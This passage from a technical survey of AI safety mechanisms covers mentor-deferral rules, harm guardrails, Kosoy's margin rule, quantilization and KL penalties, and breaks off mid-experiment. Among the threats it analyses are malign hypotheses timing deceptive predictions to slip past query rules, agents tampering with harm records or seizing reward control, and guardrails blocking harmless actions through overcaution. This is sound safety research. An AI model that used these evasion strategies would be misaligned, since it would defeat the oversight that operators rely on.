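Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the toy travel-consultant problem, with 3¹² (531,441) hypotheses about how often each of the three clients should get each of the four restaurant features. A client leaves if the restaurants make some other set of frequencies more than 100 times as likely as the right one. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves the first time a restaurant lacks one.

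With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, across 20 runs of 32,768 steps with different random seeds, and no client left. A client needs a restaurant in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of its recommendations.

The theoretical bound for this setting is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of cubed query probabilities in the experiment can't have been much more than 500, since it never exceeds the expected number of queries.

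One decision at step 1,000 shows how cautious such a small α makes the imitator. For the second client, the leading hypothesis gave a 22% probability to a restaurant with a Michelin star and good photo opportunities, but without many vegetarian dishes or unfamiliar local specialties. Another hypothesis, about four million times less probable than the leading one but still in the kept set, gave it 11%, so the imitator used 11%. Repeating the calculation for all sixteen combinations of features leaves a 63% chance that the imitator would ask about this client's restaurant.

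The experiment shows that the rule can require far fewer queries than its bound allows, at least against ordinary wrong hypotheses. In the toy problem, every wrong hypothesis predicts the wrong frequencies from the start, so each answer is evidence against many of them at once. None of the half million matches the truth until a particular moment and then deviates, which is the behavior that drives up the number of queries in Case B.

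### A pessimistic agent that seeks reward

An imitator can be expected to do only about as well as its mentor. An agent that learns from rewards might do better, but such agents usually learn by trying things out. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) showed how dangerous this can be. Suppose an agent explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Then, unless it can reach a state where it gets nearly maximal reward forever, any given event will either happen or become permanently out of its reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, it ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

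Cohen and Hutter therefore leave exploration to a mentor. Their agent also ranks hypotheses, but these are hypotheses about the world, which predict observations and rewards. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. Starting from the top of the ranking, keep hypotheses until they cover more than a share β (beta) of the posterior.
2. For each possible policy, work out the expected future reward in every kept world and take the lowest value.
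3. Find the policy for which this worst-case value is highest. Call the value Y.
4. Draw one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights. Let X be the expected reward of following that mentor in that world.
5. Draw a random positive number Z, and defer to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z or if Y is zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 3.

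If Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, X is 0.9, and Y is 0.5, the agent defers with 20% probability. It defers more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan would.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor and that its query probability approaches zero. They give no bound on how long either takes.

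The main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the release of a poisonous gas, and let μ be the true world, with prior weight δ. Consider a hypothesis that is identical to μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this pessimistic hypothesis keeps its weight relative to μ, just as malign hypotheses do before they deviate, but here the effect is protective. If the pessimistic hypothesis is among those the agent keeps, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or defers to its mentor.

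If the gloomy copy has c times the prior weight of the truth, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c × δ).

Suppose δ is 0.01 and describing E takes about ten bits, so c is about 0.001. To keep the risk at 1%, β has to be 0.9999999. The same setting covers every event with a c at least that large, and the designers don't have to list the events or even recognize them. But the agent's hypotheses must include the pessimistic copies.

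If the forty malign hypotheses were about the world instead of the mentor, the agent would keep the true hypothesis only if β were at least 80/81, or 98.8%, the same boundary as for the confidence rule. With a higher β, each malign hypothesis can still mislead the agent by predicting zero reward for a harmless action, which makes the agent avoid the action or ask the mentor. Observations would refute the prediction if someone took the action, but the agent has a reason not to take it, so the evidence may have to come from the mentor.

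The theorem does not rule out indirect influence. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns a reward of 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer who sees only the choices will therefore eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would be unlikely ever to happen if the mentor made every choice. When β is close to 1, the theorem implies that the agent is unlikely to make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor probably does. In general, the agent is unlikely to take the last step toward an unprecedented event, but it may create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor is that last step.

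A similar argument about tampering is informal, and Cohen and Hutter stress that it is not conclusive. A reward-seeking agent might suspect that its reward is whatever number someone types on a keyboard, which would give it a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent would also keep the hypothesis that its reward reflects how satisfied its operators are. Seizing the keyboard has a low value under that hypothesis, so the agent would avoid it.

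### A guardrail that predicts harm

The same ranking can also serve as a check on another system's actions. In the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, an agent suggests an action and a separate guardrail estimates how likely the action is to cause harm. If the estimate exceeds a limit C, the guardrail blocks it.

They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Following the majority would be unsafe, since the correct member might be in the minority. It is safe to follow whichever member predicts the most harm. The guardrail consults only hypotheses that pass the top-set rule, so that wild theories don't get as much influence as plausible ones.

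Write η (eta) for the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, which the paper calls δ. If α is less than η × δ, where δ is still the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − η the following holds in every round and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept hypothesis

For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, α has to be below 0.0001. The proof that the truth stays in the imitator's set also applies here, because the highest estimate in a set that contains the truth is at least as high as the truth's own estimate.

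Suppose the forty malign hypotheses predict that an action is harmless and only the true hypothesis predicts certain harm. The average predicted probability of harm is 1.2%, so a guardrail that applied a 5% limit to the average would allow the action. The top-set guardrail with α = 0.0001 blocks it. In Case B, though, a single malign hypothesis that predicts harm can make the guardrail block a harmless action. The false alarm can continue because the guardrail gets no evidence about what a blocked action would have done, whereas an imitator gets an answer whenever it abstains.

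Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions no matter how much data the guardrail has. The researchers suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help.

They also derived two simpler guardrails. One uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. After enough data, its harm estimate is never too low, but the proof requires every observation to be an independent draw from one fixed distribution and doesn't establish how much data is enough. The other drops that requirement but divides the same product by η × δ. With η and δ both at 0.01, a hypothesis with a 1% weight and a 5% predicted chance of harm gives a useless upper limit of 500%. The top-set version gives much tighter limits, although finding the kept set is harder than estimating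 the posterior alone.

#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features added to the reward, and the guardrails began with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. Episodes lasted at most 25 rounds.

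In 10,000 episodes per setting, the guardrail with α close to 1 rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. For values in between, the results resembled those of a guardrail based on the average prediction, and neither guardrail was consistently better. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths when C was 10%, because small risks accumulate. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of full episodes would end in one.

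The top-set estimate exceeded the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem requires. But when α was large, these overestimates came mainly from safer actions, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 50%.

The experiment contains no malign hypotheses. The difficulty of choosing α here comes from ordinary uncertainty about which features matter.

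#### Tampering and harm that would happen anyway

A guardrail learns what harm is from records of past harm, and an agent might tamper with those records. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well and their relative weights don't change. Bengio and colleagues point out that if α is small enough, the guardrail probably keeps both hypotheses during this period. If the hypothesis about actual harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If an attempt succeeds, the wrong hypothesis, the one about recorded harm, will fit the data better.

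*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, instead bases the threshold on how much a prediction would raise the log-odds of harm compared with abstaining. The system withholds the prediction if the increase reaches a set amount. For example, if harm has a 1% chance when the system abstains and a 2% chance when it answers, the odds roughly double. Because the threshold applies to the increase, the system doesn't withhold an answer over harm that is equally likely either way. The paper also limits the total increase over a series of decisions, since many small increases could add up.

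### Choosing α

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below δ, but overestimating δ can be serious. Suppose a designer thinks δ is 0.01 and sets α to 0.0001, but δ is really 0.000001, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. If malign hypotheses hold most of the remaining weight, the agent will drop the true hypothesis, and Case A will end in catastrophe.

Guessing α too low is safer but could require far more queries. With δ = 0.01, lowering α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes the query bound a trillion times larger. The actual increase may be much smaller, and depends on how many low-ranking hypotheses enter the kept set and when they disagree.

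Suppose the prior is based on program length. If a designer misjudges the length of the shortest accurate program for the mentor by only ten bits and changes α in proportion, the query bound changes by a factor of about a trillion.

Cohen and colleagues write that they can offer no general guidance on estimating δ, because it depends entirely on the details of the prior. They also note that the programmers probably don't know the mentor's policy, since otherwise they wouldn't need an imitator.

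## Thresholds set from the weight of malign hypotheses

None of the rules so far uses ε, the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses. The top-set rule needs an estimate of δ, the weight of the true hypothesis, and the unanimity rule needs neither number. But a designer who knows that malign hypotheses hold at most 8% of the prior also knows that they can't overturn a large enough majority. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule based on this fact in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

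### The margin rule

The rule is for an agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1. In each round, the agent adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict action 0, which gives p₀, and does the same for action 1, which gives p₁. Then:

- If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if p₁ is zero, it takes action 0.
- If p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than ε, or if p₀ is zero, it takes action 1.
- Otherwise it asks the mentor, and removes every hypothesis that predicted the other action.

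Michael Cohen, replying to Kosoy, explained why a lead of more than ε is enough. Removing the malign hypotheses from the vote would lower the leading total by at most ε, so the remaining hypotheses would still choose the same action. If one side has no weight, all surviving hypotheses agree, including the true one.

The agent never rescales the prior weights, so the required lead stays the same while the total surviving weight, S, shrinks. As a share of what survives, the leading action needs more than

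1/2 + ε/(2S).

With ε = 0.08, the threshold is 54% when S is 1, 64% when S is 0.28, and 100% when S has fallen to 0.08. The margin rule is therefore a confidence rule whose threshold rises as hypotheses drop out, until it requires unanimity.

Abstaining on a close vote is an older idea. Zhang and Chaudhuri mention a 2004 algorithm that takes a weighted vote among hypotheses and abstains if the result is near zero. In Kosoy's rule, the malign weight determines how close the vote must be to trigger abstention.

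### What the sketch assumes

Kosoy simplified the problem in three ways. There are only two actions, every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty, and a predictor always picks the action with the most weight instead of drawing one at random. She was fairly sure that removing these restrictions would be mostly a technical complication. She also made four assumptions about safety:

1. The designer knows a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and discards every lighter hypothesis at the outset.
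2. The designer knows an upper bound ε on the total weight of malign hypotheses.
3. Any predictor that uses a part of the prior without malign hypotheses is safe.
4. Asking the mentor instead of taking a safe action never makes things unsafe.

She admitted that δ and ε are hard to determine, but expected any alignment protocol to have parameters like these. She provisionally accepted the fourth assumption but said people should question it.

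The argument depends most on the third assumption. Earlier in the discussion, Kosoy considered assuming that following any non-malign hypothesis in any given round is safe. She called this cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different non-malign hypothesis.

A majority vote can have the same problem. Suppose three harmless plans for a patient each call for one daily dose of a drug, the first in the morning, the second at noon and the third in the evening. At each of these times, two of the three plans call for no dose, so an agent that follows the majority never gives the drug.

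Kosoy earlier suggested assuming that any dangerous strategy takes a long program to describe, even given a description of the mentor. In the later sketch, she assumed directly that malign-free predictors are safe. She found this plausible but wanted a formal justification.

A predictor that is safe in this sense can still be wrong. If ordinary wrong hypotheses outweigh the true one by more than ε, the agent takes the wrong action without asking. It then gets no evidence against those hypotheses and may repeat the error indefinitely. The third assumption implies only that the error does no serious harm.

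### Counting the queries

The agent asks only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε, so the heavier side has at most (S + ε)/2. The mentor's answer leaves only one side, which means that after each query

new S − ε ≤ (S − ε)/2.

Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which the surviving weight exceeds ε. Since S starts at most at 1, about log₂(1/ε) queries bring it down to 2ε.

After that, the halving gives little further help, but every query still removes at least one hypothesis. No hypothesis weighs less than δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left. The total is at most about

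log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ.

Kosoy gave the result as roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, which is the same apart from constant factors.

Suppose malign hypotheses hold at most one ten-thousandth of the prior and the true hypothesis holds at least one millionth, so ε/δ is 100. Fourteen queries reduce the surviving weight to 0.000161 or less, which leaves at most 161 hypotheses and 160 further queries. The margin rule therefore requires at most 174 queries, while the unanimity rule could require 999,999 with the same prior.

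This is consistent with Christiano's symmetric case, in which every safe rule needs a number of queries proportional to N. All but one of the N hypotheses in that case are malign, so ε is nearly 1 and ε/δ is nearly N.

Under the margin rule, an agent asks a question when the vote is close, which is also when an answer eliminates the most weight. The learner that Blanchard and colleagues designed for injected inputs does roughly the opposite, risking a prediction when it would learn a lot from a mistake. Kosoy's agent has to learn from questions because a mistake might be catastrophic.

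### Four malign hypotheses, then forty

Suppose the prior contains four malign hypotheses with a weight of 0.02 each, so ε = 0.08. The true hypothesis and nineteen other benign ones have a weight of 0.01 each, for a total of 0.20, and they all agree in the relevant rounds. Early answers have ruled out the hypotheses that held the remaining 0.72.

If the malign hypotheses deviate together, the right action leads 0.20 to 0.08. The difference of 0.12 is more than ε, so the agent takes the right action without asking. If they deviate one at a time, the right action leads 0.26 to 0.02, and again the agent doesn't ask. An agent following the unanimity rule would ask once in the first case and four times in the second.

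The four malign hypotheses survive because the agent never asks. They also survived under the bold confidence rule, where they could later deviate together and cause a catastrophe. Under the margin rule, they can remain forever without becoming dangerous because their combined weight never exceeds ε.

The agent can skip these questions because of the nineteen other benign hypotheses. In general, it doesn't need to ask about a malign deviation as long as benign hypotheses with a combined weight above 2ε, here 0.16, agree on the right action. If later answers removed the nineteen and left only the true hypothesis, its weight of 0.01 would be far too little, and the agent would ask whenever a malign hypothesis deviated. So the margin rule saves questions in the long run only if the true hypothesis has more than twice the combined weight of the malign ones, or if enough other benign hypotheses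 remain alongside it. Close copies of the true hypothesis could fill that role, provided each has enough weight to avoid being discarded at the start.

In the shared example of the forty malign hypotheses, ε is 0.80 and neither condition holds. Once the ordinary wrong hypotheses are gone, the surviving weight is 0.81. In Case A, where the forty deviate together, the catastrophic action leads by 0.80 to 0.01. This difference of 0.79 is just under ε, so the agent asks and is safe. In Case B, where they deviate one at a time, the right action leads by 0.79 to 0.02 in the first deviating round, so the agent asks again. The answer reduces the surviving weight to 0.79, so no lead can exceed 0.80 and the agent follows the unanimity rule from then on.

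| Prior | Deviation | Unanimity rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four malign, ε = 0.08 | Together | One query | No queries |
| Four malign, ε = 0.08 | One at a time | Four queries | No queries |
| Forty malign, ε = 0.80 | Together | One query | One query |
| Forty malign, ε = 0.80 | One at a time | Forty queries | Forty queries |

Underestimating ε is much worse than overestimating it. If a designer set ε to 0.08 in the forty-hypothesis example, the catastrophic action's lead of 0.79 would easily exceed the threshold, and the agent would take that action. Setting ε to 0.25 in the example with four malign hypotheses would only make the agent ask up to four unnecessary questions.

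Later in 2021, Kosoy described the wider trade-off in a comment on abramdemski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), a post about misaligned optimizers that arise inside learning systems. She expected some form of consensus rule to control malign hypotheses if the prior is good enough, but thought that any such rule would give up some capability for safety. How much capability to give up would depend on outside dangers, such as competing AI systems with bad goals. She intended the resulting system only for designing a better successor, not for products like self-driving cars. A system used that way might be able to ask many more questions than a car could.

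### An earlier scheme that counts predictors

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, an earlier proposal for acting on agreement, needs no prior weights. It starts with n predictors of human answers, at least one of which is good, and modifies Christiano's idea of searching for questions on which they disagree.

An evil predictor could exploit such a search by disagreeing on a "weird" question that is harmful to ask. For instance, its text might manipulate the person who reads it.

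The modified scheme only considers questions that come up in the normal course of work. For each one, the system does the following:

1. Compare the predictions of all predictors that have scored well so far.
2. If they are close to one another, output the consensus.
3. If they differ significantly, ask the human and output the human's answer.
4. After asking, score every predictor on how well it predicted that answer.

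A single evil predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't make the system ask a question it invented. The post expresses hope for a proof that the number of questions is not much more than linear in n. If the predictors are deterministic and one error disqualifies a predictor, the scheme is the same as enumeration and asks at most n − 1 questions.

Arbital describes a version with 100 experts that predict probabilities. The system answers if the predictions of all the experts that have done well are within a fixed tolerance of each other. It penalizes experts for bad predictions instead of eliminating them at the first error.

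With 100 deterministic predictors of equal weight, the agent asks up to 99 questions under the scheme. If the designer knows that at most five of the predictors are malign, the agent can use the margin rule, which requires a lead of more than five votes, and ask at most 11 questions. But the margin rule relies on the other 95 being safe to follow, while the scheme needs just one good predictor. The count of five also has to be right. If there were seven malign predictors, and the good one were the only other survivor, a vote of seven to one would pass the margin and the agent would do as the seven predicted.

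Either system may have to ask a question when it can't wait for an answer. The post suggests forecasting which questions will come up and asking early about any on which the predictors disagree. This brings back part of the danger in Christiano's search, so the post recommends a weak search that doesn't look inside the predictors or go through a huge number of possible questions. The questions it finds will then contain little information about the predictors' internals, and an evil predictor will have had little opportunity to shape them.

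### Mentors who act at random, and large ratios

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's sketch settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. A human who sometimes acts at random is harder to protect, because a malign hypothesis can shift the probabilities slightly instead of predicting an action the human would never take. In that case, he expected the number of queries to grow as (ε/δ)².

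He gave no derivation, but a square is plausible, since halving the size of a shift quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it.

Cohen was less sure that the deterministic result would carry over to fractional probabilities. When every probability is 0 or 1, a sum of probabilities is finite only if the terms eventually become zero, but fractional probabilities can shrink toward zero and still have an infinite sum. He had found this sometimes causes trouble, though he didn't know whether it would here.

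A coin example shows how the trouble might arise. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin in every round, and from round 10 on, a malign hypothesis overstates the chance of heads by 1/t in round t. By round one million, the overstatements add up to about 11.6, so an agent that acted on them would produce nearly twelve extra heads on average. This total grows without limit. The evidence against the hypothesis depends on the squares of the overstatements, whose sum converges. Even if the agent saw every toss, the evidence would typically reduce the hypothesis's weight relative to the truth by a factor of only about 1.2.

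The table shows how long a mentor who answers 100 questions a day would need for each estimate, leaving out constant factors and the logarithmic term.

| Malign advantage | ε/δ | Deterministic mentor: ε/δ queries | Random mentor: (ε/δ)² queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 bits | 80 | Under a day | 64 days |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 10 days | 29 years |
| 20 bits | About a million | 29 years | 30 million years |
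| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ years | 4.4 × 10⁵⁵ years |

Christiano called a linear dependence on a 100-bit gap unworkable. Cohen thought a linear dependence was acceptable, partly because he doubted that the malign hypotheses would deviate one at a time.

### Whether malign hypotheses would take turns

The term ε/δ describes the worst case, in which each query removes a single malign hypothesis. If half of the surviving malign hypotheses deviated together on each query, about 100 queries would eliminate even 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

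In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen gave two reasons to expect many malign hypotheses to make false predictions at the same time. Some moments are much better than others for influencing the world, so many of these hypotheses should choose the same ones. They would also all share the strategy of making one well-timed false prediction, though their different goals would require different ones. Hypotheses that made their false predictions together would then often contradict one another, and the mentor's answer would remove them all.

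On this view, the relevant ratio includes only malign hypotheses that strike at odd, moderately important times. Suppose 36 of the forty malign hypotheses in the shared example strike at the single best moment and the other four strike at separate times. The agent then asks five questions instead of forty.

Christiano replied that a competent malign hypothesis would avoid deviating when many others do, because the disagreement would trigger a query. Cohen argued that competence is irrelevant because no malign hypothesis has an incentive of its own to deviate early. Spreading out their deviations would help the malign hypotheses as a group by using up the mentor's patience, but any hypothesis that deviated early would be eliminated before it could benefit.

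Christiano thought this argument undermined itself. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% at the supposedly best moment and small at another, the other moment is better. Cohen had compared the malign hypotheses to firms that compete until their profits fall to zero. In Christiano's version, there are more countries to sell in than firms, so a country where competition has eliminated all profit is a bad place to sell. Cohen agreed, but said that the chance of discovery had to be weighed against how much a false prediction could achieve at each moment. Making life easier for the agent's operators would still not be a disadvantage to any individual hypothesis.

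Christiano then offered an argument that doesn't depend on how the malign hypotheses divide up the moments. Suppose the operators will answer at most a billion questions, and there are two billion competent malign hypotheses. If all the opportunities for treachery are ranked by how much harm they allow, at least one of the top two billion must have a chance of no more than 1/2 of triggering a query. A competent hypothesis can therefore do at least half as much harm, on average, as the two-billionth-best opportunity allows. If no hypothesis achieves that much, one of them has made a mistake. He noted that the argument was not fully formal because it assumes that no single hypothesis has much effect on when the agent asks.

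Cohen rejected that assumption. The malign hypotheses make their predictions first, and the agent asks whenever one that still counts disagrees, so it doesn't need to assign its questions to the most dangerous moments in advance. An attempt to exploit a moment that looks unguarded will itself trigger a question.

A malign hypothesis that understands this has two poor options. It can give up on treachery and slightly favor some of the actions the mentor might take anyway. Or it can wait, hoping that others will deviate first and that the operators will tire of the questions and loosen the threshold. Cohen asked which hypothesis would volunteer to deviate first, comparing those that do to soldiers who die storming the enemy so that the men behind them can win.

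The two arguments apply to different operators. If the mentor stops answering after a billion questions and the agent has to act anyway, Christiano's conclusion follows, because the remaining malign hypotheses can deviate unchecked. If the operators never loosen the rule, every deviation leads to a query and none succeeds, so the timing of deviations affects only how much querying is needed. Cohen said he thought in terms of what share of rounds with a query people would tolerate in the long run, rather than a total, so he could count a long enough delay as a success.

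Evan Hubinger asked why the malign hypotheses couldn't coordinate, as capable agents often do. Cohen answered that they don't interact and get only one attempt each. If two of them cooperate, a third that doesn't cooperate benefits just as much, and such defectors certainly exist because one can write them down. Hubinger replied that one can write down cooperators too. Cohen said that cooperators would need extra instructions, which would lower their prior weight, and that they would also do worse than defectors, just as people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen lose it to those who pick it early.

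Another commenter suggested that the hypotheses might cooperate because their goals overlap. One of them might rather let another malign hypothesis take control than accept a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but rare, since an agent with unusual goals would probably value a world run by an unrelated agent about as little as one run by humans.

Hubinger also described a strategy that requires no turns, in which the malign hypotheses all predict perfectly until the agent no longer consults the true hypothesis, and then all deviate at once. Cohen answered that under the top-set rule this never happens if α is low enough. The margin rule also blocks the strategy if ε is correct, because the malign hypotheses together can't produce a lead of more than ε and a deterministic mentor never refutes the true hypothesis.

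Deviations could also spread out without sacrifice or agreement if variants of one malign program use their spare bits to encode different dates for deviating. Choosing one date out of a billion takes about 30 bits. If the original program is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, each variant is still 70 bits shorter, so every one of a billion rounds could have a dissenter that far outweighs the true hypothesis. If the original program is only 20 bits shorter, each variant is 10 bits longer than the true hypothesis, and a designer who knows δ accurately can discard all the variants before the first round.

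## Limiting departure from a trusted source: quantilization and consensus sampling

The rules so far decide when to ask by comparing hypotheses. A designer who has a trusted source of actions, such as a record of what careful people do, could instead limit how much more likely the agent is to take any action than the source is. The agent can then pursue its own goal within that limit. Two methods of this kind are quantilization, which never asks for help, and consensus sampling, which abstains when its sources have too little in common.

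### Quantilization

An agent that maximizes a score may find an action that scores highly only because the designer left something out of the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The post announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, published in 2016, for an agent that stops short of maximizing. Her q-quantilizer takes four steps, where q is a number between 0 and 1:

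1. Start from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a trusted person is to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. From the top of the ranking down, keep actions until they make up a share q of the base distribution, counting only part of the last one if necessary.
4. Choose one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action the base would ever take.

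Suppose a trusted trader makes ordinary trades 99% of the time, clever trades 0.9999% of the time, and trades that crash the market 0.0001% of the time. If the score ranks crashes first, clever trades second and ordinary trades last, a maximizer crashes the market. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the top 1% of the trader's behavior, which contains the crashes and all the clever trades, so it makes a clever trade 99.99% of the time and causes a crash 0.01% of the time. Both are 100 times as likely as they were with the trader.

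No action can gain more than that. Step 4 divides the base probability of each kept action by q, and all other actions get probability zero, so an action's probability is never more than 1/q times its base probability. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ (agent's probability of a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (base probability of a ÷ q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base.

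This holds for every such harm function at once, so the designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful.

Quantilization also gets the highest expected score of any strategy that meets this limit. A strategy that gave an action more than 1/q times its base probability would break the limit for a harm function that counted only that action. The best strategy therefore gives actions this maximum probability in order of score, from the highest down, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

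The proof fails if unmeasured side effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden effects average to zero under the base, but a 0.5-quantilizer whose score happens to favor the harmful half causes a harm of 1,000 every time. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the base keeps any guarantee.

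Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score differed from the real goal. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a maximizer trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks, but only the hopping robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. At pinball, the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

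Another weakness is that the factor of 1/q can compound over repeated decisions. Suppose harm occurs only if twenty yes-or-no choices spell out a particular code. A base that tosses a coin for each choice will produce the code about once in a million attempts. A 0.5-quantilizer that makes each choice separately may produce it every time if the score favors the choice that matches the code at each step. Ranking whole sequences of twenty choices would keep the factor at 2, but the agent would have to plan all twenty together.

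Many language-model systems already use best-of-N sampling, which is closely related to quantilization. The system draws N answers from a model and outputs the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be output only if it is among the N draws, so its probability is at most N times what it was under the base, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the method exploits errors in the reward model when N is large, and proposes a pessimistic alternative whose performance does not degrade as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about large N and adds a penalty for answers that are unlikely under the base.

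### When the base is a contaminated prediction

Designers rarely know a trusted person's exact probabilities. Carey's quantilizers, for instance, had to learn them from recorded games. In practice, the base distribution is therefore likely to be a prediction of what the person would do, and a limit on departure from it is only as reliable as that prediction.

If the base is the average prediction of the agent with forty malign hypotheses, the catastrophic action has a base probability of 98.8% in Case A, where all forty deviate together. The limit on the quantilizer's risk is 98.8% divided by q, which is never below 98.8% and so gives the designer no useful guarantee. If the score also ranks the catastrophic action first, any quantilizer with q up to 0.988 takes it with certainty. A small q could help if the score ranked the right action first, but quantilization is for designers who can't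 trust the score to do that.

More surprisingly, quantilization can do worse than the confidence rule in Case B, where the malign hypotheses deviate one at a time. In the first deviating round, the base gives the wrong action a probability of only 2.5%, so a confidence rule with a 95% threshold would take the right action. But if the wrong action has the highest score, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it 25% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer always takes it, because it fills the top 1% of the base. A single malign hypothesis constructed with knowledge of how the agent scores actions can therefore cause an error that, under the confidence rule, would require the whole group to deviate together. To keep this risk at 1% with q = 0.01, the malign hypotheses that deviate in the round could hold at most one ten-thousandth of the posterior.

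### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually limit departure from the base in a softer way, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of

log (agent's probability ÷ base probability).

An agent that always takes an action the base takes half the time has a divergence of 1 bit (0.69 nats). A quantilizer's divergence is at most log(1/q), because it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. A limit on divergence alone still allows some of these ratios to be very large, because divergence is an average. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 76%, although an event that is impossible under the base stays impossible.

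With the contaminated base of Case A, the penalty even favors the catastrophic action, because it is 0.02 bits for taking that action with certainty and 6.3 bits for taking the mentor's action.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives a small example with a trusted person who never takes a certain action, an imitator that takes it with a tiny probability, and an agent that copies the imitator exactly. The person's divergence from the imitator is small and the agent's is zero, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Training the imitator reduces the person's divergence from it, and the penalty limits the agent's divergence from it, but neither limits the agent's divergence from the person.

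Their main theorem shows how much an agent could gain from this gap, even if no hypothesis contains anyone with goals. The imitator is a Bayesian predictor over all programs, and the proof runs roughly as follows:

1. For every hypothesis h about the trusted person, the prior also contains a copy that behaves like h until some event E first occurs, and from then on follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
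2. The copy's program is longer only by the description of E, of the reward, and of a search for such a policy. If that takes 20 bits, the copy has at least a millionth of the weight of h.
3. Before E, the copy and h make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.
4. When E occurs, about a millionth of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts the near-optimal policy. The agent can switch to that policy for about 20 bits (14 nats), which covers its whole remaining lifetime.

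The figure of 20 bits is only an illustration, but the actual number does not depend on how well the trusted person behaved. If seizing control of the reward is the only way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, an agent clever enough to see this could do so within the limit on departing from the trusted person's behavior as soon as something simple and unprecedented happened.

More training data helps little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the description of E gets longer and the switch is penalized more. However, Cohen and colleagues proved that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving-car developers, who keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

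Another measure of departure, total variation distance, does worse. It measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others, whatever the base probabilities were. A budget of 5% lets an agent move 5% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the trusted person would never take it. This happens even with a perfect imitation of the person.

#### A teacher who says nothing

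Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect using a language model, Mixtral, as both teacher and student. They trained the teacher with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a second model. They limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original Mixtral to a total of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

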